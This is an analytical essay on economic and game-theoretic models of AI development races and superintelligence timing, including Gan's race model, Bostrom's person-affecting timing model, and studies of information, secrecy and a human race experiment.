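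But a lower chance of catastrophe is no reason to think that customers have become less loyal to the market leader. If κ stayed at 0.075, the labs would put as much compute as they could into research, because the prize would be just as attractive and the danger much smaller. Evidence about how long an early lead lasts in the AI market would help to choose between these possibilities and would be much easier to get than evidence about catastrophes.

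### Where the fitting fails

The model can't be fitted when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. At 10%, a month of delay saves 0.63% of hazard when the labs put half their compute into research. Even without any contest, impatience and disregard for the shared hazard would make the labs speed up until a month of delay saves 0.75%. They would therefore go faster than the imposed 50%, and no positive value of κ can bring them back to it.

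This limit matters because many estimates of the risk from AI are near or below it. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median of 10%, though they weren't asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. A reader who used 10% in this model would reach almost the opposite of the paper's main conclusion, since the contest would explain none of the gap.

The fitting also fails if takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The value of a month has two parts. Delay lowers hazard by giving labs more safety knowledge, but raises it by prolonging their exposure to the systems in use. At a 50% research share and an 18-month takeoff, the knowledge part is 10.8% and the exposure part is 2.6%. In a 9-month takeoff, the same total danger occurs in half the time, so the exposure part rises to 6.4%, while the knowledge part barely changes.

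In the 9-month case, V is highest at a research share of 16% and falls at higher shares. A 50% share can satisfy the equation for the stopping point, but it is then the worst choice for a lab whose rivals are at 50%. The lab would do better to slow almost to zero or race at the 95% limit. The shortest of the AI Futures Project's median forecasts is 9 months, so the group's range includes takeoffs for which this calibration fails.

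The safety assumptions set two other limits. No value of κ works if the catastrophe probability after a 12-month pause is above about 49%, or if systems in use account for more than about 79% of the hazard. The 49% limit is uncomfortably close to the 40% target.

In all these cases, the attempt to explain a 50% research share as the labs' best choice fails, but the equations still give results if κ stays at 0.075 and the share is free to change. With a 9-month or 12-month takeoff, the labs race at 95%. With a 36-month takeoff, they put 33% into research and the catastrophe probability is 66%.

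### Results that the fitting guarantees

The headline comparison is between 18 months at a 75% risk and 69 months at a 6% risk, but the model predicts only the second pair, because Gan fitted it to the first. Many of the sensitivity tests can't show whether the 75% is right, because they refit the model to the same 75% risk and 50% research share. Racing therefore still gives a 75% risk when takeoff lasts 36 months or when systems in use account for a quarter of the hazard instead of half.

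Gan also calculates that the contest accounts for 94% of the difference between the racing lab's stopping point and the common rule's ((8.25 − 0.75)/(8.25 − 0.25)). Gan notes that the imposed racing share largely determines this percentage. Changing the size of the prize and then refitting κ does not change it.

Other conclusions depend on which choices the model gives the labs. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan finds that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit research and leaves the reward for speed unchanged. The model couldn't have shown audits persuading a lab to slow down, because it fixes safety effort and leaves auditors' findings out of the labs' decisions. In the model, if every lab had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would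 put all the compute they could into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%.

### Results that depend on the inputs

The 69-month figure is sensitive to almost everything except the contest. If safety knowledge builds up twice as fast, the research share Gan reports for the common rule implies a takeoff of about 40 months. If it builds up a quarter more slowly, takeoff lasts about 84 months. With a full-speed risk of 25%, takeoff lasts about 48 months.

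The result also depends on the discount rate. If companies chose a common rule and discounted the future at 9% a year, they would stop when V is 0.75%, exactly where labs without a contest stop in the table of the two forces. The takeoff would therefore last 55 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%, twice the baseline figure. Many companies expect returns of at least 9% a year on risky investments.

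Removing the contest first closes 69% to 96% of the gap in the tests that vary one input at a time. The paper's appendix reports that it closes 58% when the full-speed risk is 20%, and only 35% when the risk is 15%, so Gan is wrong to say that it closes most of the gap in every reported case. The claim that the contest is the main cause of racing therefore holds only for readers who think a full-speed takeoff would be very dangerous.

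### Results that hold in every reported case

The common rule is slower and safer than racing in all the reported cases. Gan proves, without using any of the fitted numbers, that it is slower whenever V rises with the research share. The proof doesn't cover every case in the paper, because V sometimes falls at high research shares, but the calculations for those cases give the same ordering.

The catastrophe probability under an unrestricted common rule also changes little, staying between 3.5% and 10% as Gan varies the full-speed risk, the length of takeoff, the rate of safety learning and the sources of hazard. The rule keeps slowing the labs until another month would remove only 0.25% of hazard, so a more dangerous technology mostly leads to a longer takeoff instead of a higher final risk. This stability depends on the low discount rate and on having no foreign rival, since the risk is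 47% when the delay can't exceed a year.

Labs also respond to better safety research by racing harder. If safety knowledge built up 25% faster and labs kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. In the three cases with faster learning, this response cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. The size of the response depends on the fitted contest, but labs race harder in all three cases.

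One lab limiting itself reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the catastrophe probability falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. The figure is 28% for a limit of 5% and 30% for a limit of 10%.

Gan reports these figures only for the baseline, in which the prize is worth exactly three times a lab's ordinary business. At that value, rivals don't react when one lab slows down very slightly. If the prize were larger, they would slow down a little in response, and if it were smaller, they would speed up. A lab deciding whether to slow down alone would therefore need to know the size of the prize to predict even whether its rivals would slow down or speed up.

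## Disagreement about what to value

Better data on the AI market could improve Gan's model by showing how much a year's lead is worth to a lab, but no data could settle how much a government ought to care about people who will be born in 2200. People who agree about every fact can still disagree about that, because it is a value judgement.

Values and facts are easy to confuse because some facts are about what people value. A survey can measure how much voters care about later generations, and the standard gamble can measure how a government weighs victory against catastrophe, but neither can establish that the government ought to act on those preferences.

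*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) is a useful example of how value premises affect a model's results, because its premise is explicit and its result is startling. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on the dangers of AI, asks when humanity should launch superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, whereas an impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later. The model treats the world as a single decision-maker with no rivals, so it is relevant to races mainly for what it implies about the value of a pause.

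### How a 97% risk can look worthwhile

Without superintelligence, the average person alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching immediately kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

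(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The arithmetic assumes that a year of life is worth the same whenever it comes, that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40, and that nothing else matters. Bostrom then changes the first two assumptions. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 expected years are worth 18.2 years today, and 1,400 are worth only 32.6. Life after a launch might also be better, which would make those years more valuable. People may also care more about the first extra decades than about later ones. To represent this, Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-weighted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics, so doubling the total makes it only 1.67 times as valuable.

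The table applies these changes one after another to the choice between launching now and never launching.

| Value assumptions | Launching is better below a catastrophe probability of |
|---|---|
| **All years count equally** | 97% |
| **3% discount rate** | 44% |
| **The same, with life twice as good after launch** | 72% |
| **The same, with diminishing returns to extra years** | 61% |

A reader commenting on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million would have made the results more extreme. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary but said it matters less in the fuller models. With a 3% discount rate, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the limit only from 44% to 45%. The choice of discount rate makes far more difference, and evidence about medicine can't settle it.

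The limits also depend on whether death is the worst outcome. Another reader feared that whoever controlled a powerful AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the first limit in the table would fall from 97% to 49%.

### How long to wait

Waiting can be better than either launching now or never launching, because safety research may reduce the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, the research cuts the catastrophe probability by a fixed fraction each year. But people keep dying of ordinary causes during the wait, at a rate of about 2.5% a year. The best time to launch is when a little more delay would cost as much in ordinary deaths as it would save by reducing the risk. If all years count equally, that happens when the catastrophe probability has fallen to

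p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (0.0007), and r is the rate of safety progress. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and p* is 18.6%. A 20% risk falls to that level in about 8 months. If research halves the risk every year, people starting from 20% should wait 2.6 years, until the risk is 3.4%. If it cuts the risk by only 1% a year, waiting helps so little that people should launch at any risk below 69%.

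The next table gives some of Bostrom's optimal delays. The value assumptions accumulate from left to right, as they did in the first table.

| Starting risk | Yearly cut in risk | All years count equally | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 10% | None | None | None | None |
| **20%** | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
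| **20%** | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| **50%** | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| **50%** | 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |

How much these values affect the best delay depends on the size of the risk and how fast it falls. If safety research halves a 20% risk every year, the best delay is roughly two to two and a half years under all four sets of values. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on which of the four sets is used.

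Whether a higher discount rate lengthens or shortens the delay can depend on a value judgement. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life is equally good before and after launch. If life is twice as good afterwards, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life.

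Bostrom also considers safety progress that speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is available now, and research cuts the risk by 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends exactly when Bostrom assumes that progress slows down, so the schedule he chose largely determines the answer.

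If AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year in the meantime, the best plan is to build AGI at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A race makes the pause difficult. As Bostrom acknowledges, the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause alone for 1.3 years without losing its lead.

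### Whose death rate?

The 40 years are an average, and few people would choose the date that suits the average person. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and all years count equally. The formula for p* then implies that someone with 10 years left should want to launch at any risk below 48%, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about four years, until the risk is 13%.

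A government has to decide whose interests come first. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the badly off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving priority to people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan would favour a later one. He rejects the idea that life beyond about 70 adds little value, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Someone who accepts that idea should prefer a much longer delay.

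### People who don't exist yet

None of these changes gives weight to future generations, and most of the criticism in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was about that omission. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people alive today want things the model doesn't count, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete position, but that it could be part of a reasonable one.

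Another critic imagined that everyone became infertile but could otherwise live out a happy life. The critic was confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, although a model that counts only the welfare of people now alive would record no loss. Bostrom answered that governments still come closer to serving their current citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Both may be right, since most people probably give future generations less than equal weight but more than the zero weight used in the model.

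One reader reran the basic model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to help later generations exist. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a delay of 8 months maximizes their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of this leaves 1,008 years and allows a delay of about 11 years. Bostrom's equations give the same figures, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6.4%. The reader also reports that every delay in the basic table becomes at least four years.

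That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the method uses the full 10% however much the wait reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, people would wait 4.5 years to reduce it to 0.6%. If there is no safety progress, waiting would not reduce the risk at all, as the reader acknowledges.

A better test is to give the survival of later generations a value of its own and find the best delay again. Suppose each person alive values it as much as a certain number of extra years of their own life, and keep the 20% risk that falls by 10% a year:

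| Value of later generations to each person alive | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 8 months | 18.6% |
| **1,400 years of life** | 7 years | 9.5% |
| **14,000 years of life** | 28 years | 1.1% |

So for anyone who cares as much about humanity's future as about their own very long life, the best delay is about ten times as long as in the basic model, even though the facts are the same. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival shouldn't necessarily wait forever, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause extinction in the meantime. If the combined risk from such dangers is 0.1% a year, the best delay is 29 years, and at 1% a year it is 8 years. Two people with this view can still disagree about the date, but only because they disagree about facts.

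While rebuilding the model, the same reader found an error in the paper's basic table of delays. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years. The reader calculated 31.4, which matches the result from Bostrom's formula. The correct delay for an 80% starting risk is 14.3 years, so the table probably repeats the number from the neighbouring cell. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's argument.

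### Everyone together, or 97% for certain

According to a footnote in the paper, the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The same reader pointed out that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years would then produce the same expected years of life as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone that life expectancy. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares about later generations has a reason to think the second is even worse, because the first would leave about 240 million survivors who could rebuild.

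In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the 97% was only meant to show when life expectancy goes up, not what risk is "acceptable", and that his later models include more considerations. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. The certain deal would also leave people very unequal, while the gamble gives everyone the same fate.

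These are good reasons for treating the two deals differently, but the model includes none of them. Its objective is the sum of expected years of life, which is the same whether people die together or separately. The reader also showed that the problem doesn't depend on the extreme figure. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 5% a year, the basic model's best launch date comes when the risk is still 32%. A person who would refuse to sacrifice 32% of humanity for the benefit of the rest has to explain why a 32% chance of losing everyone is better. Bostrom's points about equality and killing might explain why, but then the calculation should include equality and the way people die.

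### Does the launch ever come?

The reader's last objection was that people might postpone the launch forever. The model counts only people who are alive when someone runs it, and it always sets their remaining life expectancy at 40 years. If the best delay it calculates today is three years, it might produce the same result next year and the year after.

This doesn't happen in the basic model if the person running it updates the risk. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months. After six months the risk is 19.0%, and the best further delay is 2.1 months. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%, no matter when the calculation is done.

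But the objection does apply to the version with diminishing returns. For a 20% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 3.1 days. Three days later the risk has hardly changed, and a new calculation gives about three days again. This happens because the power of 0.74 makes the first few days of additional life extremely valuable, and each new calculation starts counting from zero. A version that included the decades people have already lived wouldn't have this fault.

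Bostrom recognises that real decision-makers could also keep delaying. People often care much more about today than tomorrow, so they may put off a launch each time the date arrives. If the people in charge are always healthy and fairly young, each new group may also have its own good reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide control over the launch date.

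### If AI brings wealth instead of longer life

In Bostrom's analysis, large risks are acceptable mainly because people gain extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied the benefit of faster economic growth instead. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the best number of years is highly sensitive to how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

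Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that people now value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so they value staying alive relatively more. A planner should stop using AI when people value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption, because a 1% chance of losing everything then cancels out a 10% gain in consumption.

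| Value of extra consumption | Stop after | Total extinction risk | Consumption multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every doubling is worth the same** | 40 years | 33% | 55 |
| **Every doubling is worth half as much as the one before** | 4.5 years | 4.4% | 1.6 |

Both rows have the same growth rate and yearly danger, but the planner accepts more than seven times as much total risk in the first. In the second row, even unlimited wealth would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is now. A single gamble for unlimited wealth would therefore be worthwhile only if the risk were below 14%.

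Longer lives could justify more risk than higher incomes. If all years count equally, doubling everyone's life expectancy doubles the value of their remaining lives, which would justify an extinction risk of up to 50% even if nobody became richer. Jones likewise found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Whether AI will cure ageing or only increase incomes is therefore an important factual question for anyone with these values. It matters less to someone who cares mostly about later generations, because they would consider extinction a far greater loss than either benefit to people alive today would be a gain.

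Economists can study people's choices to estimate how the value of extra consumption or years of life falls as people get more, and Bostrom's 0.74 comes from such studies. But nobody in them was choosing between an ordinary lifespan and one of 1,400 years, so using the figure here extends it far beyond the evidence. Even a perfect estimate of how individuals treat their own lives wouldn't show whether a planner should gamble with everyone's.

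### Is a model useful when the dispute is about values?

Bostrom defends the exercise by saying it is worth working out what follows from different moral positions, and that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view. A critic in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replied that the choice of view trivially determines the answer, since people should obviously take enormous risks if only those now alive matter and only AI can save them from dying of old age.

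The critic is largely right about the 97%, which follows from the premise by simple arithmetic. The timing model's results are less obvious. In that model, even people who care only about themselves should often wait several years when the starting risk is high and safety research is effective, but very slow safety progress is usually a reason to launch sooner. An advocate of a pause who argues that AI safety is making almost no progress should therefore expect a person-affecting opponent to treat that as an argument against pausing.

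Because Bostrom published his equations, a reader could also change the premise and measure the effect. The paper varies the discount rate, the quality of life, the value of extra years and the death rate, and concludes that its main result survives, but none of these tests gives any weight to later generations. A moderate weight turned 8 months into 7 years. To show which premise a conclusion depends on, a modeller has to vary that premise and report the result.

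The paper also states some conclusions more broadly than its premise allows. Its title and abstract say that it considers existing people, but the abstract opens by comparing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, without that qualification. A failed operation kills the patient but not the patient's children. The working paper says it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, whereas the online version says only that this "becomes plausible". The more cautious wording is better because the claim also depends on the medicine working and reaching everyone.

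Someone who is unsure which moral view is right might combine them. Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", in which each view gets influence according to how plausible it seems. Suppose a government gives a 90% chance to the view that later generations count for nothing, and a 10% chance to the view that they are worth 14,000 years of life to each person alive. Averaging the values gives 1,400 years and a delay of 7 years, while following the more plausible view gives a delay of 8 months. Averaging assumes that both views measure value in the same unit, and if the second view's figure were ten times as large, it would dominate the result despite its 10% chance. Choosing between these procedures is another value judgement, which the government has to make before the model can produce a date.

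## Uncertainty about the model's structure

A modeller can try every reasonable value for every input, including the moral ones, and still get the wrong answer because the equations are wrong. Doubt about the equations is called structural uncertainty, and it covers who the players are, what they can do and know, the order in which they act, and what can cause a disaster.

Varying the inputs can't reveal this kind of error. In the first example, a company could release its system or wait. Suppose it could also have released the system to a small group of customers, gaining 7 with a 1% risk of the same loss. That would have been worth 5.93, more than the 4.94 from waiting. But someone who varied the release risk from 0% to 100% would only see recommendations to release or to wait, because the model doesn't include the third option.

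Changing a model's equations can change its forecast a lot. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model, and its forecast dates for the full automation of coding became about three to five years later than before. A new model usually has some new inputs too, so the equations may not account for the whole shift. Still, a range calculated from the old model alone would have left out possible errors in its equations.

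Race models give conflicting results on whether a race becomes safer when competitors know more about each other's progress. If it does, companies should let outsiders report on their unreleased AI models; otherwise, such reports could make the race more dangerous.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A team that abandons its precautions can overtake almost any careful rival when µ is small, but it gains little when µ is large because capability then matters more.

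Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, where s is the common safety level and e is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

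s = µ / (en)

In the second situation, each team knows only its own capability, x. A strong team can afford to be careful, and the equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1). In the third, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To win, the second team would have to go below the leader's safety level by at least Δ. It would then get s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s for letting the leader win. The leader can therefore be only as careful as

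s = Δ / e

In all three situations, safety can't go above 1. The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows anything | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **1** | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **0.5** | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **0.5** | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew which methods would work or how hard the problem was. A company with a leading product knows much more, so the last two columns are now the useful comparison. Learning about a rival makes the race more dangerous in the second and fourth rows and safer in the third.

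Which teams take big risks depends on what they know about each other's capabilities. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, one close rival is enough to make the winner reckless. As µ grows, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams should share information when enmity and µ are both low, and keep it secret when either is high.

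### Adding luck to the race

The best team always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of its structure but let luck affect the result. Two states each have a performance level k, again equal to capability minus safety, and the first state's chance of winning is

P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

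The new input, m, is the decisiveness of the race. If both states take the same precautions and one leads by 0.5 in capability, the leader has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. As m becomes very large, the better performer always wins, and the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut their precautions drastically when they learn they are close. If luck also helps decide the winner, close rivals cut precautions less, because a small cut no longer guarantees victory. Luck restrains states much less when they know only their own capability, because most of the danger then comes from weak states taking risks.

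In their example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. At an m of 6, a state level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by cutting its safety level by 0.1. Someone who thinks corner-cutting helps less than this should expect openness to reduce the risk. Openness also does little harm in very decisive races in this example. When the better performer always wins, the risk under the 2013 formulas is 49.5% with either kind of information.

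Varying the inputs of the older model could not have revealed this, because no combination of µ, enmity and the number of teams lets a weaker performer win. Emery-Xu and colleagues turned the fixed assumption that the strongest performer always wins into an input, which is a good way to deal with structural uncertainty once somebody has noticed the assumption.

The model's results also depend on who can cause a disaster. In the basic version only the winner can, but a losing state may run dangerous tests too. If both states' precautions count equally, each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. With enmity at 0.9 and no information about capabilities, this lowers the safety level the states choose by up to 45%.

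The historical evidence for the two effects is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer one case for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. Their case for private information and a large gap is the missile race of the 1950s, when the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. If discovering a large gap calms a race, the American build-up should have slowed, but the United States had more than 1,000 such missiles by 1965.

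### Giving rivals time to respond

Teams in both of these models choose their safety level once, but in Fudenberg and Koh's game, the two firms can react at any moment to what they see each other doing. A firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while safety advances at a fixed speed g. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability increases.

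Suppose the hazard has a constant value whenever capability is ahead of safety. The firms' behaviour then depends on two limits:

Lower limit: (1 − g)(α − β)

Upper limit: (1 − g)α

When both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, they develop faster by 1 − g, and the lower limit is the resulting increase in their profit growth. If the hazard is below that limit, racing is worth the risk even when both firms do it, and they can't sustain pacing. But a firm that slows down alone while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes the upper limit. Between the two limits, the firms may either race or pace.

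In one illustration, Fudenberg and Koh set α to 2, β to 1 and g to 0.5, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. They then add secrecy by assuming that a firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time. The rival can see the model only after that time, which is also when the model starts to earn money or create danger. In the meantime, the firm can speed up unseen and build a lead that its rival can never close.

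If the hazard is below 0.5, firms can't sustain pacing even if they see everything immediately, and if it is above 1, they can sustain it however long this delay is. Between those limits, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. With a discount rate of 3, also from the illustration, a hazard of 0.6 lets the delay last only as long as a firm racing against a stationary rival would take to raise its profit by about 19%. At 0.75 the delay can be long enough for a 70% rise, and at 0.9 for profit to more than triple.

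So in this game, seeing a rival's progress sooner either makes restraint easier or makes no difference. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. A shorter delay wouldn't guarantee restraint, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium in the version with secrecy, whatever the delay. That version also leaves out disasters caused by a model that a company is still using only internally, which evaluators might help prevent.

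The game by Fudenberg and Koh conflicts most clearly with the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues when two rivals are exactly level and both know it. In the 2013 model, Δ is then 0, so the winner takes no precautions and disaster is certain. In the game, two level firms that start with safety caught up can keep pace with each other forever without any risk, as long as the hazard from getting ahead of safety is above the lower limit.

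The difference comes from whether the contest ends. In the older model, the first AI ends it, so a team that sees its rival skimping on safety can respond only by doing the same. Fudenberg and Koh let the firms compete indefinitely, so a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to follow. Companies selling one model after another look more like the second case. But if one final system would decide the contest, the last few months would look more like the first, and knowing that a rival was close could be dangerous.

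In Gan's model, labs also slow down if they have to publish everything, but publishing shares the research itself as well as news of it. "More information" can therefore mean different things in different models, which is another reason to compare the models' assumptions before their conclusions.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

A model can also make information irrelevant. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the moment when two players could each deploy AGI. An early version appeared in December 2025. The first to deploy pays a cost I and wins a prize V with probability π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both players D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

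Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The harm from a catastrophe, D, is in both lines, so it doesn't affect which option is better. Suppose V is 100, I is 10 and π is 0.5. If D is 200, deploying first is worth −60 and letting the rival deploy is worth −100. If D is 2,000, the values are −960 and −1,000. Deploying first is better by 40 in both cases, even though it has a large expected loss.

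Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which players deploy despite an expected loss. In the example with D at 200, it runs from 20 to 220. With D at 2,000, it runs from 20 to 2,020, so a worse catastrophe makes deployment irrational in more cases but doesn't stop players from deploying. This contradicts Fudenberg and Koh, who find that a higher hazard makes racing harder to sustain. Learning anything about the other's progress wouldn't change the result for either player, because the comparison already assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't.

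The RAND model has the same feature, but only when a country's rival is already accelerating. Tan considers only that case, arguing that the race is already under way. But both sides may still have time to stop, and if neither deploys, both avoid the catastrophe.

The cancellation also depends on the assumption that waiting doesn't affect safety. Elsewhere, Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on safety research. Suppose that by holding back, a player delays deployment long enough for π to rise from 0.5 to 0.6, even though the rival still deploys first. Holding back is now worth −0.4D, and deploying first is worth 40 − 0.5D. Deploying first is better only if D is below 400, so a large enough catastrophe does deter deployment.

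If the player instead believes its rival is more careless, the effect reverses. With π at 0.5 for itself and 0.4 for its rival, it gains 40 + 0.1D by deploying first, so a larger catastrophe gives it more reason to race. Tan includes this case and calls the extra term the "saviour premium". The size of the catastrophe can therefore deter a player from racing, encourage it or make no difference, depending on how the modeller thinks the player's choice affects safety.

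### What people do in a race game

All these models assume that players work out their best strategy. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they play a race for money. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each representing a company.

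In every round, each participant chose Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

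The table gives a player's expected points if each side makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| **60%** | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

If these are the only two strategies, Unsafe is the better reply to a Safe rival when the maximum risk is below 51.5%, and the better reply to an Unsafe rival when it is below 92.1%. At 10%, then, a player should always choose Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt in which each player should match the other. (The 10% version isn't even a prisoner's dilemma, because both players earn more if both are Unsafe.)

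If players can also copy what their opponent did in the previous round, the stag hunt is replaced by opposite predictions at 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han add two such strategies, one that starts with Safe and one that starts with Unsafe. At 60%, always choosing Safe is no longer an equilibrium, because a rival could take one Unsafe step and then copy the Safe player, winning a nine-round race with a setback risk of about 7%. At 90%, starting with Safe and then copying is the only equilibrium. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, this player falls half a step behind and stays there, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback and keeps about 16.6 points. A player who always chose Unsafe against the same opponent would expect 6.8.

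People did neither. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) reports the predictions of an evolutionary version of the four-strategy game, in which players tend to switch to strategies that earn more. The table compares these predictions with the choices people made from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Predicted Unsafe choices | People's Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
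| **10%** | 99.2% | 64.0% |
| **60%** | 98.0% | 55.8% |
| **90%** | 1.9% | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that people would be safer at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers' evolutionary model fit the results better when they made players respond much less to earnings. In the original setting, a player almost always copies someone who earns 50 points more. In the best-fitting setting, this happens only about 62% of the time. They chose that setting after seeing the data, so the better fit is weak evidence for the model.

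The difference between the 10% condition and the other two is also uncertain. The researchers added that condition later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The effect of the lower risk was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for nationality and other differences.

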